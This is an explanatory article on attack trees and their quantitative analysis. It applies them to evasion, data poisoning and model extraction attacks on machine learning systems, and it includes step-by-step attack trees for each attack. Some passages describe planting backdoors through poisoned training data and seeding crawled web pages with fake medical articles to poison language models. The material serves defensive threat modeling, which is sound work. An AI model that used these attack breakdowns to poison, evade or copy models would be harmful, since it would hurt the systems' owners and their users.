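# Attack trees and attack-defense trees for machine learning systems

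## Attack trees and the three attacks on machine learning models

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and it splits into smaller and smaller steps until each is simple enough to judge on its own. Security engineers use attack trees to find a system's weak points and to compare possible attacks, for example by cost or chance of success. The method was developed for burglaries and computer break-ins, where a step usually either works or fails. Analysts now also draw attack trees for machine learning systems, which learn their behavior from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Attacks on these systems are seldom such clear successes or failures.

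### Opening a safe

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method with a burglar who wants to open a safe. In outline the tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find the combination written down
    - Get the combination from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
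        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so as to open it easily later

The first line is the root, the attacker's overall goal. The lines with nothing beneath them are the leaves, steps that the analyst does not break down further. An attacker can achieve an OR node through any one of its children, so a burglar who can cut the safe open does not need the combination. An AND node requires all of its children. Eavesdropping is the only AND node here, because the owner must say the combination while the attacker is listening. Schneier offered the tree as an incomplete sample and invited readers to think of further attacks.

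Schneier then marked each leaf as possible or impossible and worked upward. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With the values Schneier chose for illustration, only cutting the safe open and bribing the owner remained possible. Leaves can also hold other yes-or-no properties, such as whether an attack needs special equipment, and numbers such as cost, which have their own combination rules.

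Schneier's tree cannot express the order of steps, although order matters in its last branch, where the burglar must install the safe badly before opening it. If an analyst split that branch into two leaves under a plain AND, the attack would count as complete whichever step came first. Later authors therefore added the ordered AND, often written SAND for "sequential AND", whose children must succeed in a given order.

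Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave the ordered AND its first formal foundation. Their example is an attacker who wants full administrator rights on a file server. On one route the attacker uses a flaw in the file-transfer service (ftp) to upload a list of trusted machines, then uses that trust to run commands remotely (rsh), and finally exploits a memory error on the server (lobf) to rise from ordinary user to administrator. Each step depends on the one before it. The other route needs two flaws in the login system, one in its ssh service and one in an encryption library (rsa), and the attacker may exploit them in either order. The whole tree fits on one line:

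OR( SAND( SAND(ftp, rsh), lobf ), AND(ssh, rsa) )

### Where the method came from

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a machine might fail. In *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021) trace fault trees to Bell Labs, where engineers introduced them in 1961 to study ballistic missiles. Weiss applied the idea to security in 1991 under the name "threat logic trees", with a tree for obtaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer, and Amoroso made a similar proposal in 1994. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), the name "attack trees" first appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998), by Salter, Saydjari and colleagues. Writers often credit only Schneier, one of its four authors. Kordy and colleagues counted more than 30 related methods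 for modeling attacks and defenses as of 2012.

Attack trees had no agreed mathematical meaning for several years, until Mauw and Oostdijk supplied one in *Foundations of Attack Trees* in 2005. They defined an attack as a collection of leaves that together suffice for the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all its attacks, which they called an attack suite. In their example, the root is a free lunch. One branch requires the attacker to order a meal and leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. This branch contains two attacks, and the complete tree contains six. The definition doesn't include the subgoals between root and leaves, so two trees that group the same steps differently are equivalent if their attack suites are the same.

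### Done or not done

The basic attack tree is binary. Each leaf is either done or not done, and a function of those yes-or-no values determines whether the attacker reaches the root. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, write this "structure function" as *f*(*v*, *A*), where *v* is a node and *A* is the set of leaves that the attacker completes. Its value is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

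- If *v* is a leaf, *f*(*v*, *A*) = 1 when *v* belongs to *A*.
- If *v* is an OR node, *f*(*v*, *A*) = 1 when the value is 1 for at least one child of *v*.
- If *v* is an AND node, *f*(*v*, *A*) = 1 when the value is 1 for every child of *v*.
- In all other cases *f*(*v*, *A*) = 0.

An attack succeeds if the function equals 1 at the root. For example, an attacker who wants a victim's PIN can either steal the notebook in which the victim wrote it (*n*), or intercept the victim's transactions (*t*) and break the weak encryption that protects them (*p*). In logical notation, the tree is *n* ∨ (*t* ∧ *p*). Intercepting the transactions alone does not reveal the PIN, so {*t*} fails. Three sets of leaves succeed: {*n*}, {*t*, *p*} and {*n*, *t*, *p*}.

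The last of these includes wasted effort, since a thief with the notebook doesn't need to break any encryption. A minimal attack is a successful attack that fails if any one of its leaves is removed. The PIN tree has two minimal attacks, {*n*} and {*t*, *p*}. The safe has eight, of which seven are single leaves and one is the pair of steps that make up eavesdropping. Adding a step never makes a successful attack fail in a tree of this kind, so the list of minimal attacks is enough to determine whether any other set of leaves succeeds. If a tree contains an ordered AND, the analyst must also record which steps precede which.

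A leaf may also belong to more than one branch. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a pickpocket who can succeed by skill or by luck but must walk next to the victim in either case, so "walk next to the victim" is a shared leaf. The yes-or-no calculation is still easy with shared leaves, but calculations with probabilities need more care.

Analysts disagree about what a leaf stands for. In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) found that some authors treat leaves as actions and others as subgoals. In one published tree, they found nodes that seemed to stand for events, situations and even objects, such as "Database". This ambiguity does little harm in the safe example, because a burglar who finishes cutting the safe open has also achieved the subgoal of opening it. It matters a good deal for a machine learning model, because almost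 any attacker can alter a photograph, but the model may still judge it correctly. A leaf labeled "alter the photograph" could refer to the alteration alone or to an alteration that makes the model misjudge the photograph.

### Diagrams that are easy to confuse with attack trees

Fault trees use the same yes-or-no mathematics as attack trees. Budde and colleagues illustrate this with a wooden gate. The gate can break because its planks rot or because its hinges rust, which takes iron hinges, humid air and enough time. A burglar can get through the same gate by cracking the planks or by dislodging the hinges, which takes a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Both cases give the same tree, an OR over one leaf and an AND of three. But a burglar chooses the more promising route, while rot and rust each proceed at their own pace, so analysts combine probabilities differently even when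 the two trees have the same shape.

An attack graph maps the states that a system can pass through during an attack. Software can build one from a description of a network and the known weaknesses of its machines. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) explains that each node is a state of the network and each arrow is a move from one state to another, such as the use of a particular vulnerability. An attack is a path from a starting state to a state in which the attacker has what they want. In one small example, a virus exploits one weakness to move the network into a new state, then exploits a second to gain full control. An attack graph may have several goals and may contain loops, for instance when an attacker keeps repeating an action that has failed. An attack tree has one goal and no loops, so the basic notation has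 no natural way to show an attacker trying the same step again.

Two more names cause confusion in machine learning. A decision tree is a kind of classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its inner nodes are conditions on the input ("is the income above this amount?") and its leaves are the model's outputs. An attacker can target a decision tree, but the tree does not describe an attack. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) presents a search procedure in which each node holds a candidate prompt for a language model, not a subgoal, and the procedure discards less promising candidates during the search.

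An attack-defense tree, by contrast, extends the attack tree by adding the defender's countermeasures, such as an alarm on the safe. The analyst can break a countermeasure down into steps and attach the attacker's response to it, such as cutting the alarm's power.

### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

Researchers have described many attacks on machine learning models, and three matter most here. In one the attacker changes the input, in another the attacker changes the training data, and in the third the attacker uses only the model's answers.

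In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the trained model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites researchers who put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier. In well-known cases, image classifiers have mistaken stop signs for speed limit signs. Often a human sees nothing wrong with the altered input, although an attack does not have to be subtle to work.

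Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, if a company trains its spam filter on messages that users have sorted, a spammer can add advertisements labeled as legitimate mail to teach the filter to let similar ones through. Some poisoning attacks are meant only to make a model less accurate. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misjudge inputs that contain a particular pattern but has little visible effect otherwise.

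In a model extraction attack, the attacker steals a model by collecting its answers to queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes how companies charge for each use of their models over the internet while keeping the models secret. A customer can send such a service many inputs, record the answers, and train a new model on the resulting pairs. The copy may behave almost identically to the original, whose owner paid for the data, expertise and computing time. Some attackers want the original's internal parameters or architecture instead of a working imitation.

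What an attacker can do depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders study white-box attacks to learn how the model performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only make queries. A query consists of one input and the model's answer, which may be only a label ("stop sign") or may include a confidence score. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000.

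An attacker who doesn't know the target model's internals can train a surrogate model, a stand-in they can inspect freely. They can then use white-box methods to prepare altered inputs on the surrogate and try those inputs on the target. These attacks often carry over because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar distinctions. Model extraction can supply the surrogate, in which case stealing the target model is a step toward evading it.

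### The difficulty

Researchers usually report the result of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack met a stated criterion. If an attacker alters 1,000 photographs and the classifier misjudges 870 of them, the attack success rate is 87 percent. The stickers on a road sign may fool a camera at one distance and fail at another, or stop working when the light changes. In extraction, the stolen model might agree with the original on 80 percent of inputs or on 95 percent, and no fixed threshold determines when it counts as a copy. An attacker who can make 10,000 queries will generally get further than one who can make 100, so the result of an attack is a curve of success against the number of queries rather than a single figure.

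A leaf in an attack tree takes a yes or no value. Schneier also allowed analysts to give a leaf a probability of success, meaning the chance that the attacker completes that step. Before using the 87 percent as that probability for a machine learning attack, an analyst must define what counts as completing the step and what resources the attacker may use.

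## How costs and probabilities are carried from the leaves to the root

Once every leaf has a number, the analyst can calculate one for the attacker's goal. The rules depend on the quantity. If an attack needs two steps, the analyst adds their costs but multiplies their probabilities.

For example, an online shop might use an image classifier to block pictures of banned goods. An attacker has three ways to try to get one banned image past it: evasion by repeated queries, evasion with a surrogate model, and poisoning. The tree below gives each leaf an invented cost and probability of success.

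- Get a banned image past the filter (OR)
  - Query route (AND)
    - Open a trade account: 0.5, $10
    - Query attack, altering the image until the filter accepts it: 0.5, $200
  - Surrogate route (AND)
    - Open a trade account: the same leaf as above
    - Train a surrogate on the filter's answers: 0.8, $300
    - Transfer, in which an image that fools the surrogate also fools the filter: 0.4, $20
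  - Poisoning route (AND)
    - Insert doctored pictures into data that the shop collects: 0.6, $60
    - The shop retrains the filter on that data: 0.9, $0
    - The backdoor works: 0.7, $40

A trade account lets a seller upload pictures in bulk and see which ones the filter rejects. Anyone can upload a single picture, so the poisoning route does not need the account. The calculations below assume that the leaves succeed or fail independently and that the attacker pays for each step whether or not it works.

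### Attribute domains and the bottom-up procedure

Mauw and Oostdijk gave a general method for such calculations, which most research on attack trees still follows, according to Oliveira and colleagues. The method uses an attribute domain, which consists of a set of values *V*, an operation ∇ for OR nodes and an operation Δ for AND nodes. Both operations must be commutative and associative, so that the order and grouping of a node's children don't affect the result. For minimum cost, *V* contains amounts of money, ∇ takes the minimum of the children's costs and Δ adds them.

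The definition of a tree's value starts from its minimal attacks, the sets of leaves that succeed with no step to spare. The analyst combines the leaves of each minimal attack with Δ, then combines the results with ∇. If *α*(*a*) is the value on leaf *a*, this gives

value of the tree = ∇ over all minimal attacks *A* of ( Δ over all leaves *a* in *A* of *α*(*a*) )

The shop tree has three minimal attacks, one for each route. They cost $210, $330 and $100, so the minimum cost is $100.

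A list of minimal attacks can become very long. If an AND node has 20 OR nodes beneath it, each with two leaves, the tree has only 61 nodes but more than a million minimal attacks. The bottom-up procedure does not need the list:

1. Put a value on each leaf.
2. Find a node whose children all have values. Combine those values with ∇ if it is an OR node and with Δ if it is an AND node.
3. Repeat step 2 until the root has a value.

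This takes one calculation per node, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The same procedure works for many attributes once the analyst has chosen the two operations:

| Attribute | OR (∇) | AND (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | minimum | sum |
| Minimum time, one step after another | minimum | sum |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
| Minimum skill | minimum | maximum |
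| Probability of the likeliest attack | maximum | product |

The skill required at an AND node is the maximum required by any of its children, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can also manage the easier ones. The cost is the sum of the children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step.

A tree with an ordered AND may need a third operation. In the pickpocket example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the thief needs 15 units of time to walk next to the victim. The route that relies on skill also requires 3 units of quick finger work. These steps can run in parallel, so the route takes max(3, 15) = 15. On the route that relies on luck, a traffic accident lasting 1 unit must happen after the thief has reached the victim, so the times add up to 16. The fastest attack therefore takes 15. Calculating the minimum skill does not require the third operation,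 because waiting for one step does not make the next one harder.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that the procedure can also carry curves instead of single numbers. For example, a curve can give the probability that a step has succeeded by a given time.

### The distributive law

The definition combines the leaves of each attack first and chooses among attacks last. The bottom-up procedure makes choices along the way. To see why the results agree, regroup the shop tree so that the account appears only once:

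OR( AND(account, OR(query attack, AND(surrogate, transfer))), AND(insertion, retraining, backdoor) )

The bottom-up procedure takes the cheaper of the query attack ($200) and the surrogate with transfer ($320), then adds $10 for the account. The definition adds $10 to both options before choosing. Either way the cheaper option costs $210, because 10 + min(200, 320) = min(10 + 200, 10 + 320). In general terms this is the distributive law:

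*x* Δ (*y* ∇ *z*) = (*x* Δ *y*) ∇ (*x* Δ *z*)

An attribute domain that obeys this law is a semiring. On a proper tree, in which no node has more than one parent, the bottom-up procedure then gives the value in the definition. Mauw and Oostdijk also proved that equivalent trees have the same value under this law, so an analyst's choice of subgoals cannot change the result.

The law can fail for attributes that look reasonable, such as Mauw and Oostdijk's example of the cost of defending against every attack. AND takes the minimum because the defender can stop an attack by blocking only the step that costs least to block, and OR takes the sum because the defender must stop every attack.

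Suppose that the shop could block fake trade accounts for $500, query attacks for $300 and surrogate training for $400, and that preventing transfer would cost more than any of these. Leaving poisoning aside, the definition gives $300 + $400 = $700, because it adds the cost of stopping each attack separately. The bottom-up procedure on the regrouped tree gives min($500, $300 + $400) = $500. The $500 figure is more useful here because blocking fake accounts stops both attacks, but it is not the value given by the definition.

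### Two questions called "probability"

An analyst who asks for "the probability of a successful attack" may have either of two questions in mind.

One calculation finds the attack most likely to succeed. An AND node multiplies its children's probabilities, and an OR node takes the maximum. The query route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the surrogate route 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the poisoning route 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378, so poisoning is the most likely to succeed. The calculation obeys the distributive law because multiplying two options by the same probability never makes the less likely one more likely than the other. It assumes that the attacker tries only the most promising route, and only once.

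The other question is about total success probability, the chance that at least one route works if the attacker tries them all. AND still multiplies, but OR now combines probabilities *x* and *y* into 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*. On the regrouped shop tree the calculation runs as follows:

- Surrogate and transfer: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Query attack or surrogate with transfer: 1 − 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.66
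- The account and either of these: 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33
- Any route, including poisoning: 1 − 0.67 × 0.622 = 0.583

The result, 0.583, describes an attacker who is willing to pay for every route. Engineers use the same calculation for fault trees.

*Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Jürgenson and Willemson, 2008) criticized an earlier model by Buldas and others, in which the attacker always picks exactly one child of an OR node. A real attacker may well try several if the risks are low and the chance of success is high. The single-route figure of 0.378 for the shop's filter would considerably understate the threat from such an attacker.

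Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues write total success probability as a sum over all successful sets of leaves, including those that are not minimal. Each term multiplies the success probabilities of the leaves in the set by the failure probabilities of the leaves outside it. Total success probability is not an attribute domain in the sense used here, because an attribute domain uses only the minimal attacks and the leaves in them.

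The distributive law also fails. The query and surrogate routes together have a probability of 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 when the account is outside the OR, but 1 − 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.37 when the account's probability is multiplied into each route first. The bottom-up procedure still gives the correct total on a proper tree with independent leaves, but the analyst cannot regroup the tree freely.

Terminology varies on this point. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) calls total success probability an attribute domain because its definition of the term does not require the distributive law. The paper allows the bottom-up calculation only if the tree contains no dependent actions.

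### When two branches share a leaf

Without the regrouping, the account stands in two branches. If the analyst treats those as two separate leaves, the bottom-up procedure gives

1 − 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.622 = 0.608

instead of 0.583. The calculation lets the account fail on the query route and succeed on the surrogate route. In reality there is only one account, and if the attacker can't open it, both routes fail together.

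The error is small here but can be much larger. If ten routes all depend on one account, which the attacker has a 10 percent chance of opening, and every other step is certain to work, the true probability of success is 0.1. Treating that account as ten independent accounts gives 0.65.

Double counting can also make an attack look harder than it is. If both children of an AND node need the same step, which succeeds with probability 0.5, the attacker needs that step to succeed only once. But the bottom-up procedure multiplies 0.5 by itself and gets 0.25.

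The shared account does not affect the shop's minimum cost, because no single route includes it twice. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example in which sharing does affect cost. An intruder must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to enter an office. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. Alternatively, the intruder can distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. The bottom-up procedure gives min(30, 100) + min(100, 80) = $110, but an intruder who uses one badge for both pays only $100.

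The higher figure is correct if each use requires a new badge, which is how Mauw and Oostdijk treat repeated steps. If the badge is reusable, the lower figure is correct.

Some attributes do not have this problem. An attacker who needs the same skill twice does not need more of it, since max(*x*, *x*) = *x*. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up procedure remains correct with shared leaves if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged, for both operations, and if adding steps to an attack never improves its value. Minimum skill and minimum parallel time meet both conditions. Minimum cost fails the first because the procedure adds the cost of a shared step more than once.

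#### Why there is no general shortcut

Regrouping removed the shared leaf from the shop tree, but this isn't possible for every tree. For example, if an attacker needs any two of three passwords, no arrangement of AND and OR nodes uses each password only once.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared nodes is NP-hard, so computing attributes over semirings is also NP-hard in general, although some cases, such as minimum skill, are easy. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every large example, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The theorem first appeared in an earlier version of the work, Budde and Stoelinga's *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021).

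The proof uses the classic logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or not *y*". In the corresponding attack tree, each variable has one leaf for "true" and one for "false", joined by an OR. Each condition is an OR over the matching leaves, and a single AND joins all the ORs.

With *n* variables, every successful attack needs at least *n* leaves, one from each pair. An attack with exactly *n* leaves exists only if some consistent choice satisfies all the conditions. A fast method for finding the smallest attack would therefore also solve the logic problem. Finding the smallest attack is difficult because the same leaves appear in both the pairs and the conditions.

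#### Binary decision diagrams

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues deal with shared leaves by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram. Each node of the diagram stands for one leaf of the tree and has one exit for "done" and one for "not done". Every path through the diagram visits the leaves in the same order, though it may skip some, and ends at 1 for success or 0 for failure. Parts of the diagram that continue identically are merged. A path visits each leaf at most once, so it cannot count a shared leaf twice.

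The calculation starts at the two end points and works back to the first node. For an attribute such as minimum cost, each node gets the value

(value at the "not done" exit) ∇ ( (value at the "done" exit) Δ (value of the leaf) )

For minimum cost, end point 1 has a cost of $0 and end point 0 has an infinite cost. In the office example, the diagram can begin with the badge. If the intruder forges it, the cost is $100 and nothing else is needed. If not, the intruder must distract the guard and follow an employee, which together cost $110, so the minimum is $100.

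Rauzy had introduced a similar method in 1993 for the failure probability of fault trees, and it also gives the total success probability of an attack tree. Each node's value is now an average of its two exits, weighted by the leaf's chances of success and failure. For the shop, with the account first in the order, the calculation starts from the last leaf:

| Leaf and its probability | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Value of the node |
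|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor works (0.7) | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Retraining (0.9) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.630 |
| Data insertion (0.6) | 0.630 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Transfer (0.4) | 1 | 0.378 | 0.627 |
| Surrogate (0.8) | 0.627 | 0.378 | 0.577 |
| Query attack (0.5) | 1 | 0.577 | 0.789 |
| Account (0.5) | 0.789 | 0.378 | 0.583 |

The table covers all 128 combinations of success and failure in seven short calculations. If the account, the surrogate or the transfer fails, the attacker can still fall back on poisoning, so the value 0.378 applies in all three cases and the analyst calculates it only once.

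In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Its size also depends on the order of the leaves. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but rules of thumb often produce a small diagram.

Analysts can save work by evaluating a self-contained part of the tree separately and replacing it with a single leaf. The poisoning route shares nothing with the rest of the shop tree, so one leaf with probability 0.378 can replace it. Ordered ANDs are harder to handle because an ordinary decision diagram does not record which step the attacker completed first. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left open the problem of how to efficiently evaluate trees with both ordered ANDs and shared nodes.

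### Keeping cost and probability together

Calculating cost and probability separately can produce a misleading pair of numbers at the root. Suppose the shop checks its data more carefully, so that inserting doctored pictures costs $360 instead of $60. The poisoning route then costs $400 but is still the most likely to succeed, with probability 0.378. The query route is the cheapest, at $210. The root therefore shows a cost of $210 and a probability of 0.378, although no single route has both.

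A Pareto front keeps the two numbers for each attack together. It contains the attacks that no other attack dominates. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one. With the more expensive poisoning, the front has two entries:

- Query route: $210, probability 0.25
- Poisoning route: $400, probability 0.378

The surrogate route drops out because, at $330 and 0.16, it costs more than the query route and is less likely to work.

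The bottom-up procedure can compute the whole front. Each leaf starts with one cost-probability pair. An OR node collects the pairs of its children. An AND node forms every combination of one pair from each child, adding the costs and multiplying the probabilities. After each calculation the analyst discards the dominated pairs, which is safe because adding the same step to two attacks cannot make the worse one better than the other. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that sets of undominated pairs also form a semiring, so the decision-diagram method can compute fronts for trees with shared leaves.

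These fronts compare minimal attacks and therefore suit an attacker who will follow one route. An attacker who can pay for several has more options. At the original prices, where poisoning costs $100, the undominated plans are:

| Routes the attacker tries | Cost | Total success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | $100 | 0.378 |
| Poisoning and queries | $310 | 0.534 |
| All three | $630 | 0.583 |

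The surrogate route adds $320 to the attacker's cost and only about five percentage points to the chance of success. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker values the goal. Jürgenson and Willemson model an attacker who chooses a set of steps in advance and tries them all. The attacker's expected outcome is the probability of success times the gain, minus the expected expenses, which include penalties such as fines. In their example, the attacker needs *C* and either *A* or *B*. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and has expected expenses of 1,100, and the goal is worth 10,000. Trying *A* and *C* gives an expected outcome of 4,200. Adding *B* as a backup raises it to 4,380.

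If the shop's attacker faces no penalties, the best choice under the same formula is poisoning alone when the banned image is worth $1,000, poisoning plus the query route at $3,000, and all three routes at $10,000. A single probability at the root of the tree doesn't show how the choice depends on the attacker's motives.

Comparing every possible set of steps takes a lot of computing time. Jürgenson and Willemson tested their method on 500 random trees, which they limited to 27 leaves each because larger trees took too long.

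Newer methods can find Pareto fronts for much larger trees. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) reports tests on fronts that show the trade-off between the defender's costs and the attacker's. On trees without shared nodes, the bottom-up procedure took less than a second on average, even with several hundred nodes. A method based on decision diagrams handled trees that had shared nodes, with up to 325 nodes in total, in under 30 minutes.

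An attack can do damage without reaching the root. For example, an intruder who never gets administrator rights may still destroy files along the way. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) therefore also assigns damage to intermediate nodes and counts attacks that never reach the root. Choosing the most damaging steps within a budget resembles packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited size, and even the simplest version of the cost-damage problem is NP-complete.

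### "What does the attack cost?"

Kordy and colleagues found in case studies that people often put questions to a tree that have no single answer. "What are the costs?" does not specify whether the attacker or the defender is paying. "What are the attacker's costs?" still leaves open whether the analyst wants the minimum, the maximum or the average. They recommend that a question about one side's costs, time or similar quantities specify four things:

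- the quantity, such as cost or time
- whether the answer should be a minimum, a maximum or an average
- whose cost or time it is
- how the steps are carried out, for example in parallel or in sequence, and with or without reuse of tools

Their example is "What are the minimal costs of the proponent, assuming that reusing tools is infeasible?" The proponent is the side whose goal is at the root, here the attacker. "Minimal" means that the attacker's OR nodes take the lowest of their children's costs, and the assumption that tools can't be reused means that AND nodes add their children's costs. In the office example, allowing reuse lowers the minimal cost from $110 to $100.

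In the shop example, the attacker must spend at least $100 to complete one route. Trying all three routes costs $630 with one account, or $640 if the query and surrogate routes need separate accounts. The defender's costs cannot be derived from the dollar amounts on the attacker's leaves.

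## Breaking evasion, poisoning and extraction into steps

The shop tree gave each route two or three leaves without explaining the choice of steps. The three trees below are more general, and an analyst would cut them down to fit a particular system. Each leaf has one of four labels:

- *open access*: a step that any customer or passer-by can take, such as opening an account
- *intrusion*: a break-in or a theft of credentials, as in an attack on any other computer system
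- *owner*: something that depends on the model's owner, such as whether the owner retrains the model
- *statistical*: a step whose outcome depends on how a model learns from data or responds to inputs

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) also separates machine learning steps from conventional ones. Because a single attack often needs both, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs, to cover attacks on machine learning systems as well as conventional attacks.

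### Evasion

- Make the model misjudge an input (SAND)
  - Prepare an altered input (OR)
    - Work with the real weights (SAND)
      - Steal the stored weights: intrusion
      - Find an alteration that fools the model: statistical
    - Work with a surrogate (SAND)
      - Obtain a surrogate (OR)
        - Copy the target through its answers: see the extraction tree
        - Train a model on similar data: statistical
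      - Find an alteration that fools the surrogate: statistical
      - The same alteration fools the target: statistical
    - Work with the target's answers (SAND)
      - Get access to send queries: open access
      - Change the input until the target misjudges it: statistical
  - Deliver the altered input (OR)
    - Submit it as a file: open access
    - Swap it in on its way to the model: intrusion
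    - Show it to a camera or other sensor (SAND)
      - Put the altered object in place: open access
      - The alteration still works through the sensor: statistical

The weights are the parameters the model learned in training. The root is an ordered AND because the attacker must first obtain an altered input, such as a modified photograph, and then deliver it to the model.

Preparation is an OR node because any one of the three methods is enough, though they differ in what the attacker has to know. The first requires complete knowledge of the model, which usually requires a break-in. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, a study of a hospital assistant built on a large language model, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) note that a white-box attacker may first have to compromise part of the infrastructure to learn the parameters. The second method requires only a stand-in for the model, and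 the third requires only the model's answers.

If a tree makes "get information about the model" one step and "make the altered input" the next, the second step is a single leaf with a single number, whichever kind of information the attacker has. If an alteration works 95 percent of the time with the real weights and 40 percent of the time with a surrogate, no single number is right for both. The tree could then combine the low cost of a surrogate with the success rate of stolen weights, a combination no real attack has.

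The tree has no final leaf for "the model misjudges the input", because the statistical leaves already cover it. Once the attacker has made an alteration, whether it fools the target is already determined, even if the attacker finds out only on delivery. In the shop tree, transfer from the surrogate to the filter has a probability of 0.4. Adding a leaf for the filter's mistake, also at 0.4, would count the same event twice and reduce the probability to 0.16.

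The delivery routes are alternatives too, but the physical one has an extra requirement. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) mentions specially made glasses and clothes that help the wearer evade a facial recognition camera. Wearing the glasses is easy, but they must also work from the camera's angle and in its light, so the physical route needs a second, statistical leaf. When the shop's attacker works by repeated queries, delivery takes no extra work because the upload that the filter finally accepts is itself the delivery.

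### Poisoning

The next tree describes a backdoor triggered by a chosen pattern. The analyst can drop the last leaf for an attack that only makes the model less accurate.

- Make the model misjudge inputs that contain the pattern (SAND)
  - Get altered data into the training set (OR)
    - Falsify data at the source (OR)
      - Publish or submit material that the owner will collect: open access
      - Take over a device or supplier that provides data: intrusion
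    - Change the data in storage: intrusion
  - The altered data survive filtering (OR)
    - The owner does not filter these data: owner
    - The altered data pass the owner's filter: statistical
  - The owner trains the model on the data: owner
  - The model learns to react to the pattern: statistical
  - Deliver an input with the pattern: see the evasion tree

The first OR follows *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which distinguishes data falsified at the source from data falsified in storage. *Attacks, Defenses, And Tools* (2022) divides poisoning into injecting new samples and modifying existing ones. Both divisions are sound, and an analyst can nest one inside the other.

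The root is an ordered AND because altered data that arrive after the last training run have no effect. NYU Langone, a medical center in New York, describes how attackers could time false medical information online to match known web-crawling schedules, so that it ends up in the training data of language models. Eric Oermann and colleagues there demonstrated how to hide fake articles on websites in invisible code, such as a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia.

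Filtering is an OR because the data survive if nobody checks them or if they pass the check. These two cases can't both occur, but the formula for total success probability still works if the second leaf's probability is the chance of passing a filter given that one exists. If there is a 30 percent chance that the owner does not filter, and altered data pass half of all filters, the probability that the data survive is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

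#### Should poisoning be an AND or an OR?

Nagaraja and Bahsi's two papers on the hospital assistant word the conditions for poisoning differently. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) list three conditions in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*: access to the training data or pipeline, an active schedule for retraining or fine-tuning, and weak filtering. They write that "these form AND conditions", because poisoning is feasible only when retraining is exposed and unprotected. The companion paper lists the same three conditions with "or" before the last one, then describes what attackers can do "when these conditions are satisfied".

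The conditions should be read as joined by AND, because a retraining schedule does not let an outsider change the data, and changing the data has no effect if the hospital never trains on them. The plural "these conditions" in the companion paper also suggests that "or" is loose wording.

The difference would greatly affect a calculation. With AND, the three steps of the shop's poisoning route cost $100 and succeed with probability 0.378. With OR, the attacker needs only one step, and retraining is both the cheapest and the likeliest to succeed. The shop does the retraining itself, so the attack would cost nothing and succeed with probability 0.9 even if the attacker did nothing.

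An OR node would also mislead the defender, because locking down the training data would seem useless as long as the hospital kept retraining its model. With an AND node, blocking any one of the three conditions stops the attack.

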